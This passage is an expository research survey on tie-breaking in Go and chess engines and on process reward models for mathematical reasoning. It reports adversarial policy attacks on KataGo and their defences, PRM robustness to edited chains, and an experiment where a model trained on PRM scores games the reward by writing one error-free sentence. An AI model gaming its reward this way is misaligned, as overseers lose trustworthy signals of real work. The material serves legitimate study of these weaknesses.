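The strongest open-source Go programs follow the design of AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A neural network gives each legal move a probability, called the prior, through its policy, and estimates the chance of winning from a position through its value function. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations.

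Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the search rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program. Each search consists of many playouts. A playout starts at the current position and goes down the tree of positions that the program has already examined. At each one it takes the move $c$ with the highest

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

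$V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after move $c$, on a scale from about −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win. $P(c)$ is the prior, and $N(c)$ is the number of earlier playouts through $c$. The sum is over all the moves available in that position, and the constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$, which is 1.1 in KataGo, sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, so the search tries them before it has much evidence about them. When a playout reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree and includes the network's estimate in the average for every move on the path.

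After the last playout, the program picks each move with a probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power $1/\tau$, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). When $\tau$ is low, the program almost certainly plays the most visited move. It trains by playing against itself, adjusting the policy to match the visit counts and the value function to predict who won.

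If all the moves have the same value, only the second term differs between them. The search then keeps choosing the move with the largest $P(c)/(1+N(c))$, which evens out these ratios and makes the visits roughly proportional to the prior. For example, if three winning moves have equal values and priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then out of 800 playouts, about 480 go to the first move, 240 to the second and 80 to the third. Training then fits the policy to these counts, so the preference can persist even though it doesn't affect who wins.

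More search reduces the prior's influence only if the moves differ in value. If two moves have priors of 0.8 and 0.2, then by the formula the move with the lower prior needs a lead of about 2.3 percentage points in win probability to get half of 800 playouts, and about 0.23 points to get half of 80,000. If the moves have equal win probabilities, the split stays near four to one however long the search runs.

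Learned values rarely tie exactly, even when the moves lead to the same result. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program of the same type, against tablebases, which record the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. The network valued the winning moves at 0.85 and 0.39 but put the drawing move above both, at 0.91. The program selected the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

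Such mistakes were rare. In about 1.58 million positions with a queen against a rook, a strong network made 4,011 of them when it played from its policy alone and 46 when it ran 400 simulations per move.

### Why a winning program gives away points

A value function trained only on wins and losses gets the same target for a half-point win as for a twenty-point win. If two moves each leave a 99.9% chance of winning, the choice between them depends on the prior or a small error in the estimates. Few moves in a Go endgame score as many points as the best one, so a program that chooses among winning moves without regard to points will lose points on average.

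*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019) describes giving up points while winning as a known weakness of AlphaGo-like programs, and cites two endgame moves from a published AlphaGo game. Observers of AlphaGo's games against itself have described leads of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrinking to half a point over the last twenty moves, without the winner changing. These accounts cover particular games, and none includes a count of how often the program gave up points or how many it lost.

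A Go program that gives up points may be choosing a safer move rather than choosing carelessly among winning moves. If one move keeps a ten-point lead with a 97% chance of winning and another keeps a one-point lead with a 98% chance, a program that maximises its chance of winning should take the second and give up nine points. An observer needs to know whether the lower-scoring move really was safer to tell the two cases apart.

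Under the rules, indifference among winning moves doesn't change the result as long as the program's estimates are right. It is a nuisance for people who use these programs to study their own games, since the suggested move may be a poor one that happens not to lose. Win rates are also a coarse measure for researchers comparing moves, because they bunch up near 0% or 100% in lopsided positions. For that reason, *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which builds Go positions for testing language-based agents, compares moves by KataGo's estimated lead in points.

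### Adding points to the objective

Maximising the expected margin, the obvious fix, can lead to reckless play. In an invented example, a safe move wins by 1.5 points 99% of the time and loses by 1.5 otherwise, so its average margin is 1.47. A gamble wins by 60.5 points 20% of the time and loses by 10.5 otherwise, so its average margin is 3.7. A program that maximised the expected margin would choose the gamble and lose four games in five.

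Go programs from before AlphaGo judged positions by playing semi-random games, called playouts, to the end. They had a tiebreaker that limits the risk of putting margin ahead of winning. In one version, winning or losing determined 90% of a playout's score, and an S-shaped function of the margin determined the other 10%. If both parts run from 0 to 1, every win scores at least 0.9 and every loss at most 0.1, so a loss can never score higher than a win. But the program averages many playouts, so a move with better margins can still score higher than one with a slightly better chance of winning.

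KataGo has a similar arrangement. According to Wu, it maximises the expected value of

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c_{\mathrm{score}}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

where $x$ is the final margin, $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and $b$ is the width of the board. The program sets $x_0$ at the start of each search to the margin that its network expects. The constant $c_{\mathrm{score}}$ was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

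The arctangent flattens out for large margins. With a constant of 0.4, a 19-wide board and $x_0 = 0$, a half-point win is worth 1.01, a win by 20.5 points 1.21 and a win by 100.5 points 1.35, so the first twenty extra points add more than the next eighty. If $x_0$ stayed at zero, a player 50 points ahead would be on the flat part of the curve and would gain little from a few more points. Resetting $x_0$ keeps those points valuable. For the invented example, with $x_0$ at 1.5, the formula gives the safe move 0.98 and the gamble −0.65.

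KataGo can still give up a little safety for points. Near $x_0$, one extra point adds at most about 0.013, equivalent to two thirds of a percentage point of win probability. A point counts for less when the margin is more uncertain, because the program averages the curve over a range of possible margins. These figures are for the 2019 training run. *Board evaluations unbiased by komi*, a 2022 forum thread, lists later settings that weight a "static" and a "dynamic" score term separately.

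Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap. Predicting the score and territory also made training more efficient. A test run without these predictions needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength, probably because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. Some moves still tie on score, so Wu wrote a rule by hand that makes KataGo slightly favour passing when passing and playing on would lead to identical scores.

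### Handicaps and shorter wins

Morandin and colleagues took another route with SAI, a program for the smaller 9×9 board. Its network gives two numbers for each position instead of a single chance of winning. They determine the chance of winning for any number $x$ of extra points:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+k+x)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the expected difference in points on the board and $k$ is the fixed bonus, positive for the player who receives it and negative for the other. The number $\beta$ measures how sharply the chance changes with each point, which amounts to confidence in $\alpha$.

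Suppose one move leads to an expected win by 20 points and another to a win by 15, with $\beta$ at 0.5 for both. The chances of winning are 99.995% and 99.945%, which a search can barely distinguish. With a hypothetical 20-point penalty, they become 50% and 7.6%. SAI can compare moves at such a penalty or average over a range of penalties. At the extreme, it treats every position as even and tries to gain every possible point, which could lead it to take risks that a player with a safe lead should avoid.

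A finished game shows only who won at one value of the bonus, which is not enough to determine both numbers. Morandin and colleagues therefore started some training games from positions in the middle of earlier games and changed the bonus to make those positions even. In their tests, SAI beat a professional player and made fewer moves that lost points than Leela Zero, a program trained only to win.

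Chess has no margin of victory, but a winning program can still shuffle its pieces without making progress. In May 2020, the Leela Chess Zero project (Lc0, 2020) announced a network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The search could use this prediction to prefer shorter wins. The project hoped this would reduce shuffling, but the announcement did not report a measured reduction.

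Delay can also turn a win into a draw, since a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Haque and colleagues counted any move that preserved a theoretical win as correct, even if it delayed the win, so two moves they rated equally may lead to different results. They left open how often the program would run into the fifty-move rule.

The developers chose these tiebreakers, none of which follows from the goal of winning. In a game with both a margin and a length, such as Go, the choices would lead to different play, because the quickest way to secure a win may well be to stop contesting points that would widen the margin.

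### Attacks on KataGo

A program can choose arbitrarily among the moves it rates as winning without harm only if those moves really do win. Wang and colleagues looked for positions in which KataGo's estimates were badly wrong. They trained an attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network to predict the replies. The resulting attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, so they do not beat it by playing Go well.

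One attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured a corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker also passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still contained the attacker's stones.

This result was disputed because human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then win easily. Some people suggested that KataGo had passed early because it had learned or been set up to play the human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its features for human-style play, and that no rules were more common in its training than the ones used in the attack. KataGo's developer put those rules at a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ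 only in details irrelevant to the attack.

KataGo therefore lost under the rules it was given, which its network receives as an input. But the attack is weak evidence about how well it judges who controls the board. The same final position has a different winner under each scoring convention, so this case is closer to a task that can be read two ways than to an ordinary blunder.

Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. But the fix introduced a new error in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, because the program could not pass when it should.

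A second attack works however the score is counted. The attacker lures KataGo into connecting its stones in a large closed loop, then surrounds and captures the loop. Against the strongest KataGo network of the time, the attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one playout), which is more than enough to beat the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

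KataGo's value function typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Defences

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with looped groups. The original attacker soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this and two other defences would work against newly trained attackers.

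Researchers ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large loops.

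| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Win rate of a new loop attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on looped positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on looped positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates do not rank the defences, because the programs differ in strength and the attackers had different amounts of training. The nine rounds did help. A separately trained attacker beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. Still, human players see the variations that defeated the defended programs as minor, and find them no harder to handle than the original loops. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little effort, but that it was hard to extend the defence to a slightly different attack.

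The transformer also lost, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions, but they did not test this. Their results also predate KataGo's current networks, including a large model added to its training site in April 2026. Only a new attack would show how well that model resists.

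### Value estimates in unusual positions

A value function is a prediction fitted to the positions that came up in training. Looped groups were "normally very rare", according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack's companion website. An estimate of 99% in those positions therefore had less training data behind it than the same estimate in an ordinary endgame, and the two can't be told apart from the number alone. KataGo's score term, which acts as a tiebreaker, did not prevent the losses either, presumably because it relies on the same network and so shared the error of counting the doomed stones as safe.

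Search helps when it reaches positions that the network judges correctly. In the chess endgames, the errors that Haque and colleagues followed in detail were corrected with enough simulations. Before that point, search can make things worse. In one position, the policy alone chose the winning pawn move, but misleading values led the search to choose a drawing move until it had run about 2,700 simulations. Against the loop attack, KataGo's network presumably made the same mistake in most of the positions in its search tree, so averaging more of its estimates would have given little warning until the search reached the capture.

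A win estimate also depends on the opponent. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. At the start of the deciding game, that head start was worth about 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin lost the first game with the same head start. Three games are too few to test a probability, but if the 99% came from a program like KataGo, it was an estimate for games between copies of the program, not between the program and a human.

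### Fixed results and open requests

The loop attack exploits a hidden error, like a bug in a software patch that passes its tests. In a game, playing on under agreed rules can in principle always expose the error by showing whether the group survives, and training can use the result to correct the value function. A value function that scores reasoning steps can get similar feedback when the final answer can be checked.

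A request in words may have no final result to check against, as a game does. If one program for "return the three highest scores" keeps repeated values and another drops them, running both for longer will never show which the request meant. The nearest equivalent in Go is the dispute over passing, which players could settle in advance by naming a set of scoring rules. Go's rules also count points, which provides a natural second criterion for choosing among winning moves. Because the request for three scores has no second criterion, the selector has to supply any tiebreaker.

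## What does a process reward model reward in a chain of reasoning?

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, so it can give different scores to two solutions that reach the same answer through different reasoning. Which solution scores higher depends on how the PRM's developers labelled the steps in its training data and on the rule that combines the step scores into one score for the whole chain.

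### Three ways to label a step

People can read a chain and mark each step right or wrong. The annotators of PRM800K, a widely used public set of such labels for mathematics, stopped at the first error. Human labeling is expensive, so many developers use a cheaper method called Monte Carlo estimation. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label is the share of these continuations that reach the known answer. Math-Shepherd, another public dataset, has labels of this kind. Developers can also ask a language model to judge the step directly.

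Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that these methods measure different things. A person or an AI judge decides whether the step is valid, while a continuation label estimates whether solutions that continue from that step tend to be correct, much as a value function in Go estimates whether a position tends to lead to a win.

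Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and a chain cancels the 6 on top against the 6 below, leaving 1/4. The step is invalid, since the same move would also turn 13/34 into 1/4. But 1/4 happens to be the right answer here, so nearly every continuation reaches it and the step gets a high label. A valid step can also get a low label if the model that continues from it is weak. When a chain adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, the first step, 1 + 2 = 3, is valid, but a weak model may make a mistake in one of the 98 remaining additions. A stronger model's continuations would give the same step a higher label.

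### What the labels do to the scores

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained PRMs on all three kinds of label. For the continuation labels, they ran eight continuations from each step and labeled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. They tested each PRM by having it choose among eight solutions to problems from seven mathematics and science benchmarks. They also tested it on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first wrong step in a chain or judge that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty chains and the accuracy on sound ones.

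| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and a majority vote over the same eight solutions did better than any of these PRMs, at 66.2%. The differences on ProcessBench are much larger. The first two rows are the fairest comparison because both PRMs learned from the same solutions. The human labels are for different solutions, all to problems from one benchmark.

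On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on continuation labels found the first error in 12.1% of faulty chains and passed 54.4% of sound ones. The PRM trained on human labels found the first error in 29.8% and passed 86.3%. A PRM that wrongly flags almost half of all sound chains will often choose among them based on its own mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to noise, because the model that writes the continuations may reach the right answer after a wrong step or fail after a right one. They kept only the solutions in which the first error was at the same step according to both the continuation labels and an AI judge, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this remainder did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Requiring more than one successful continuation for a step to count as right made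 both test results worse, perhaps because a valid step in a hard problem may lead to the answer only once in eight tries.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

ProcessBench includes 521 chains that, like the one for 16/64, reach the right answer through at least one wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs located the error in these chains. The figures below combine the results they report separately for the four problem sets.

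| PRM | Training labels | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Continuations | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | People | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and AI judge in agreement | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and AI judge in agreement | 66% |

The first two PRMs started from the same language model, so the gap between 4% and 33% is good evidence that the training data determine how readily a PRM accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. However, the test is stricter than selection requires, because a PRM that misses the exact location of an error may still score the flawed chain below a sound chain.

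Best-of-N accuracy cannot show this tolerance of flawed reasoning, because a right answer counts in full however the chain reached it. A PRM can even score lower for marking down flawed chains that end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues had people check right-answer solutions by a Qwen model and found that the share with flawed reasoning grew as the problems got harder.

In the same study, four openly available PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's own, each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs may be scoring the answer more than the reasoning that leads to it.

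### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N selection ranks candidates by a single score, so a system must combine the step scores. Suppose chain A has ten steps that each score 0.95, and chain B has three that each score 0.90. Two common rules are to multiply the step scores and to take the lowest one. Multiplying ranks B higher, at about 0.73 to A's 0.60, while taking the lowest ranks A higher, at 0.95 to B's 0.90.

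| Rule | Chain A | Chain B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest step score | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
| Product of step scores | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 0.90³ ≈ 0.73 | B |

The product favours B because every extra step multiplies the total by a number below 1. This can be reasonable, since a longer chain has more places to go wrong. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, and errors occur independently, the product is the probability that the whole chain is valid. But when both chains are sound, the product still ranks B first, only because B has fewer steps.

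Scoring a chain by its minimum step score also favors shorter chains when scores vary from step to step. Suppose each step of a sound chain scores 0.99 half the time and 0.90 otherwise, at random. A three-step chain then has a minimum of 0.99 one time in eight, and a ten-step chain about one time in a thousand. The arithmetic mean doesn't favor shorter chains in this way, but adding easy steps can raise it.

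The best rule for combining step scores also depends on the labels used in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying makes sense for scores that measure whether each step is valid, but not for scores learned from continuations, because every continuation score in a chain estimates the same chance of reaching the right answer. If ten steps in a row each score 90%, the chain's chance is still about 90%, but the product is 35%. In their tests, PRMs trained on continuation labels selected solutions better with the last step's score, while the others did better with the product or the minimum.

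In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how much the rule for combining step scores matters when everything else stays fixed. In one part of the study, Zheng used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score 32 solutions to each of 1,000 problems, half from GSM8K (school mathematics) and half from MATH-500 (competition problems). Zheng compared the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the product's $T$-th root for a chain of $T$ steps.

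| Problem set | Different chain chosen | Both choices right | Product accuracy | Geometric mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 121 of 500 | 107 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 216 of 500 | 149 | 74.4% | 73.8% |

The rules chose different chains for 337 of the 1,000 problems, but only 19 of those problems had one right choice and one wrong one. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore miss most of the rule's effect on which reasoning is selected.

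A chain with the lower geometric mean can have the higher product only if it has fewer steps, so, rounding aside, the product rule selected the shorter chain in all 337 cases. Having fewer steps doesn't make these chains worse choices. In 374 of 420 pairs of chains selected by different rules from unedited solutions, most reviewers had no preference. This is only moderate evidence, because the records don't establish that every reviewer worked independently.

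A chain with fewer steps may also have a gap in its argument. Zheng deleted one step from a chain, had the PRM score the chain again and returned it to the pool. Removing a step that scored 0.7 divides the product of the step scores by 0.7, which raises it by 43% unless the PRM lowers the other scores in response. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it. Zheng tested seven scoring models on two problem sets. In all 14 combinations, the deletion changed which chain was selected more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen PRM, the difference was only one or two points, too small to rule out chance.

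Developers have different reasons for choosing a rule to combine step scores. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules and found the mean slightly ahead, but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which covers problems with images, uses the geometric mean, partly because one very low step score pulls it down sharply. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that the last step's score and the product of the step scores gave average accuracies within about one point of each other, and it uses the last step's score by default.

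*SCAN* (2025) tried a rule that groups chains by their final answer, adds up the minimum scores of the chains in each group, and returns the answer with the largest total. This worked better than taking the single chain with the highest minimum. Like a majority vote, the rule also gives weight to how often the generator produces each answer.

### Changes in wording and length

In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues edited chains from ProcessBench and recorded how the scores changed. Some edits kept the meaning and others introduced a mistake or a mismatch with the question. The table gives average changes for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

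| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs barely changed their scores for the harmless edits, but the Skywork PRM also changed its scores little for an unfounded assumption. The Qwen PRM gave some chains with such an assumption far lower scores and others almost the same score as before, a difference hidden by its average. An earlier version of *Reward Under Attack* likewise found that many corrupted chains kept the same score or still received a high one. Tiwari and colleagues also calculated the total score differently for each PRM, using the minimum step score for Qwen and the last step's score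 for Skywork.

A score change of 0.03 is small compared with the penalty for an error, but it may reverse the order of two sound chains that score 0.97 and 0.96. Wording may therefore affect ties even when the average change is near zero.

The last two rows are relevant to tasks with more than one reading. The Qwen PRM gave a much lower score when the chain's numbers contradicted the question, so it does use the question. But it scored chains almost as highly without the question as with it, presumably because most chains restate the information they need. A chain that follows one of two permitted readings does not contradict the question, so neither result suggests that the PRM would score it lower for following that reading.

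Studies disagree about whether PRMs favor longer steps. In *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model lengthened steps without changing their meaning, and the longer versions scored higher. Tiwari and colleagues found that the same kind of edit lowered scores slightly. The two studies tested different PRMs, which may explain the conflict. In *CoLD*, a correction for length reduced the average selected solution on MATH-500 from 556 tokens (word fragments) to 313 and raised accuracy from 44.8% to 49.2%. The 16 candidates therefore included shorter solutions that were right at least as often. However, the correction includes a direct penalty on length, so the shorter selections alone don't prove that the original PRM was biased toward length.

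In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 chains, about half of which contained a deliberate error. They inserted steps that restated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and added phrases such as "clearly". Restated steps raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth for 47.6% of chains. Reordering raised the score from Math-Shepherd's PRM by that much for 32.8% of chains. Confident phrases had less effect, producing a rise of that size in at most 13.9% of chains for any PRM.

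Their analysis of restatements uses the arithmetic mean. If a chain has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone adds $m$ restatements with an average of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the mean changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r\right)$$

A chain with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, where the third step is wrong, has a mean score of 0.70. Adding two restatements that each score 0.9 raises the mean to 0.77 because they dilute the low score, but the minimum stays at 0.1. Since half the chains contained an error, dilution may account for part of the 47.6%, in which case the combining rule is as much at fault as the PRM.

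### Training a model to please a PRM

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, using PRM scores as the only reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To see why scores had risen, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to other AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. By this measure, 43% of the gain came from style. The rest remained after rephrasing, but given the low accuracy, it wasn't evidence of sound solutions either.

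With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that only detects invalid steps does not penalize it. A continuation label would do little better at first, because a strong model could still solve the problem from there. Validity does not measure progress, so evidence of progress has to come from the final answer.

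These experiments put far more optimization pressure on a PRM than choosing among a few ordinary candidates does. The AIME problems were also much too hard for the small model, so it had little chance of earning a high score by solving them.

### Newer training methods

Most PRMs treat each partial chain as a separate case. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, link the cases together. Their PRM estimates the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning is free of unresolved errors after step $t$. For each step it predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. Then

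$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

with $p_0 = 1$. Suppose the first step of a chain has a break probability of 0.1, so that $p_1$ is 0.9. The second step makes a likely error, with a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1, and $p_2$ falls to 0.19. The third step notices and corrects it, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.7, and $p_3$ recovers to 0.75. Gan and colleagues use the last value as the chain's score, so a chain that goes wrong and recovers can compete with one that was right throughout. Under the minimum, it would keep a score of 0.19.

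The links let the PRM learn from final answers as well as from step labels. When it predicts the outcome wrongly, training adjusts its break and repair predictions for every earlier step. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and three times as many examples labelled only by outcome. Their comparison shows what each source contributes. In the beam search column, the PRM ranked partial solutions during generation, and the system kept the best four at each stage.

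| Labels used in training | Best-of-N accuracy | Beam search accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Removing all step labels lowered best-of-N accuracy by 0.2 points and the ProcessBench score by 9.6. The result agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues, from a different method and newer models. Step labels alone may have performed poorly partly because there were so few of them.

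Gan and colleagues therefore measure more than selection accuracy. They used ProcessBench and beam search, trained models with the PRM's scores, and checked its break and repair predictions against an AI judge on about 10,000 pairs of steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), whose method learns step scores from outcome labels alone, reports results on ProcessBench and best-of-N. Its best-of-N comparison follows the original papers in multiplying the step scores of some PRMs and taking the minimum for others, so the results reflect how the scores were combined as well as the PRMs themselves. All these tests measure whether a PRM can find errors or reach right answers, and none examines how it chooses among sound chains.

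### PRMs that write out their reasons, and PRMs for agents

Some PRMs, such as the one in *R-PRM* (2025), write an analysis of a step before judging it. Early evidence that written reasoning helps find errors comes from general models that Zhang and colleagues prompted to act as judges. On ProcessBench, o1-mini, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9, compared with 78.3 for the best PRM and 61.2 for the ordinary model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. These models differ in many ways besides the length of their reasoning, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

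Shihab and colleagues used a small Llama model to judge step-by-step correctness. Their edits lowered the correlation between the judge's scores and correctness by at most 0.014, compared with up to 0.152 for the PRMs. They treat the judge as a control and don't recommend such judges over PRMs in general.

A judge's written reason gives a person something to check. It could state which interpretation of the problem the judge has assumed, but it doesn't have to. Some judges of research mathematics, described earlier, gave high marks to solutions that adopted one of several plausible interpretations without saying so.

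For agents, a step is an action such as a search, a command or an edit to a file. Zheng cites ToolPRMBench, a 2026 benchmark for PRMs that score tool-using agents, and warns that methods from mathematics don't carry over automatically. Researchers would have to redefine what counts as a step and when one is necessary, and find a way to replay the environment. Continuation labels also require replay, since every continuation must start from the same state of the files or website.

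Validity is also harder to define for actions than for algebra. If someone asks an agent to free ten gigabytes of disk space, it might clear a cache or delete old log files. Either action would pass a check of the free space, but whether deleting the logs was a valid step depends on whether the person wanted to keep them.

### When every chain is sound

The main argument for PRMs is that checking each step makes a verifier prefer sound reasoning to lucky answers. The evidence supports this for PRMs trained on labels that track validity, but it isn't true of PRMs in general. With the same starting model, human labels raised the share of located errors from 4% to 33%, and combined labels raised it further. Good best-of-N results don't establish that a PRM prefers sound reasoning, because a reward model that gives each solution a single overall score can do almost as well. In tests by Zhang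 and colleagues, one such model with 72 billion parameters reached 68.9% in best-of-8, and their PRM of the same size reached 69.3%.

The argument also doesn't cover ties between sound chains. If every step in two chains is valid, validity labels give all the steps the same target, so a perfectly trained PRM would score the chains equally. A real PRM will still score them differently, perhaps because one uses an unfamiliar method or has more steps, but training on these labels doesn't make those differences a measure of quality.

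Continuation labels distinguish between sound partial chains by how easily a particular model can finish them. This favours methods that the model handles well, and the preference matters most when a system discards partial solutions early.

Continuation labels can also depend on how the answer key interprets the task. Suppose a training problem asks for the three highest scores in the list 90, 90, 80, 70, and the answer key says 90, 90, 80. A chain that begins by removing repeats will almost never lead to that answer, so its first step gets a low label. A person who considered both interpretations acceptable could mark the same step valid. Trained on enough such problems, the PRM could learn the answer key's interpretation as a rule of correct reasoning and apply it even when users meant the other one.

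A principled choice among sound chains would need a stated criterion beyond validity, training examples in which sound chains differ on that criterion, and a test made of pairs of such chains. Some work has begun on the criterion. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), PRMBench classifies the errors in its test chains under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) trains models with a reward that multiplies a score for useful steps by penalties for redundant or flawed ones and by a mild bonus for brevity. Because the terms multiply, brevity raises the reward only if the steps are also useful.

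Such criteria suit chains that differ only in how they reach an answer. The reviewers had no preference in 374 of 420 pairs, which suggests that the choice may matter little in those cases. Conciseness does not help choose between the two readings of the list, because both chains can be short and valid throughout but give the user different answers.

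## What do verifiers and judges prefer besides correctness, and why?

Learned selectors favour correct answers, and the best beat a majority vote by a wide margin. They also favour features that have little to do with correctness, such as an answer's position in a list, its length or its resemblance to the selector's own writing. Any of these can decide the choice between answers that fit the evidence equally well.

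### Verification compared with voting

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small language models answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, a verifier read one solution for each distinct answer and chose among them without seeing the vote counts. The table gives the share of problems with a correct final answer. JEEBench, the hardest set, comes from an engineering entrance exam.

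| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checking its own answers | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, filling in a form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Perfect selector | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The small models filled in the same form as GPT-OSS-120B, quoting each fact a solution relied on and marking whether the solution used it correctly. Those two rows differ only in the verifier, and changing it turned a loss into a gain. Half of the problems favour GPT-OSS-120B because they were altered versions that it had helped to approve by solving them. On the original problems alone, its free-form choices still beat the vote by 4.5 to 13.2 points.

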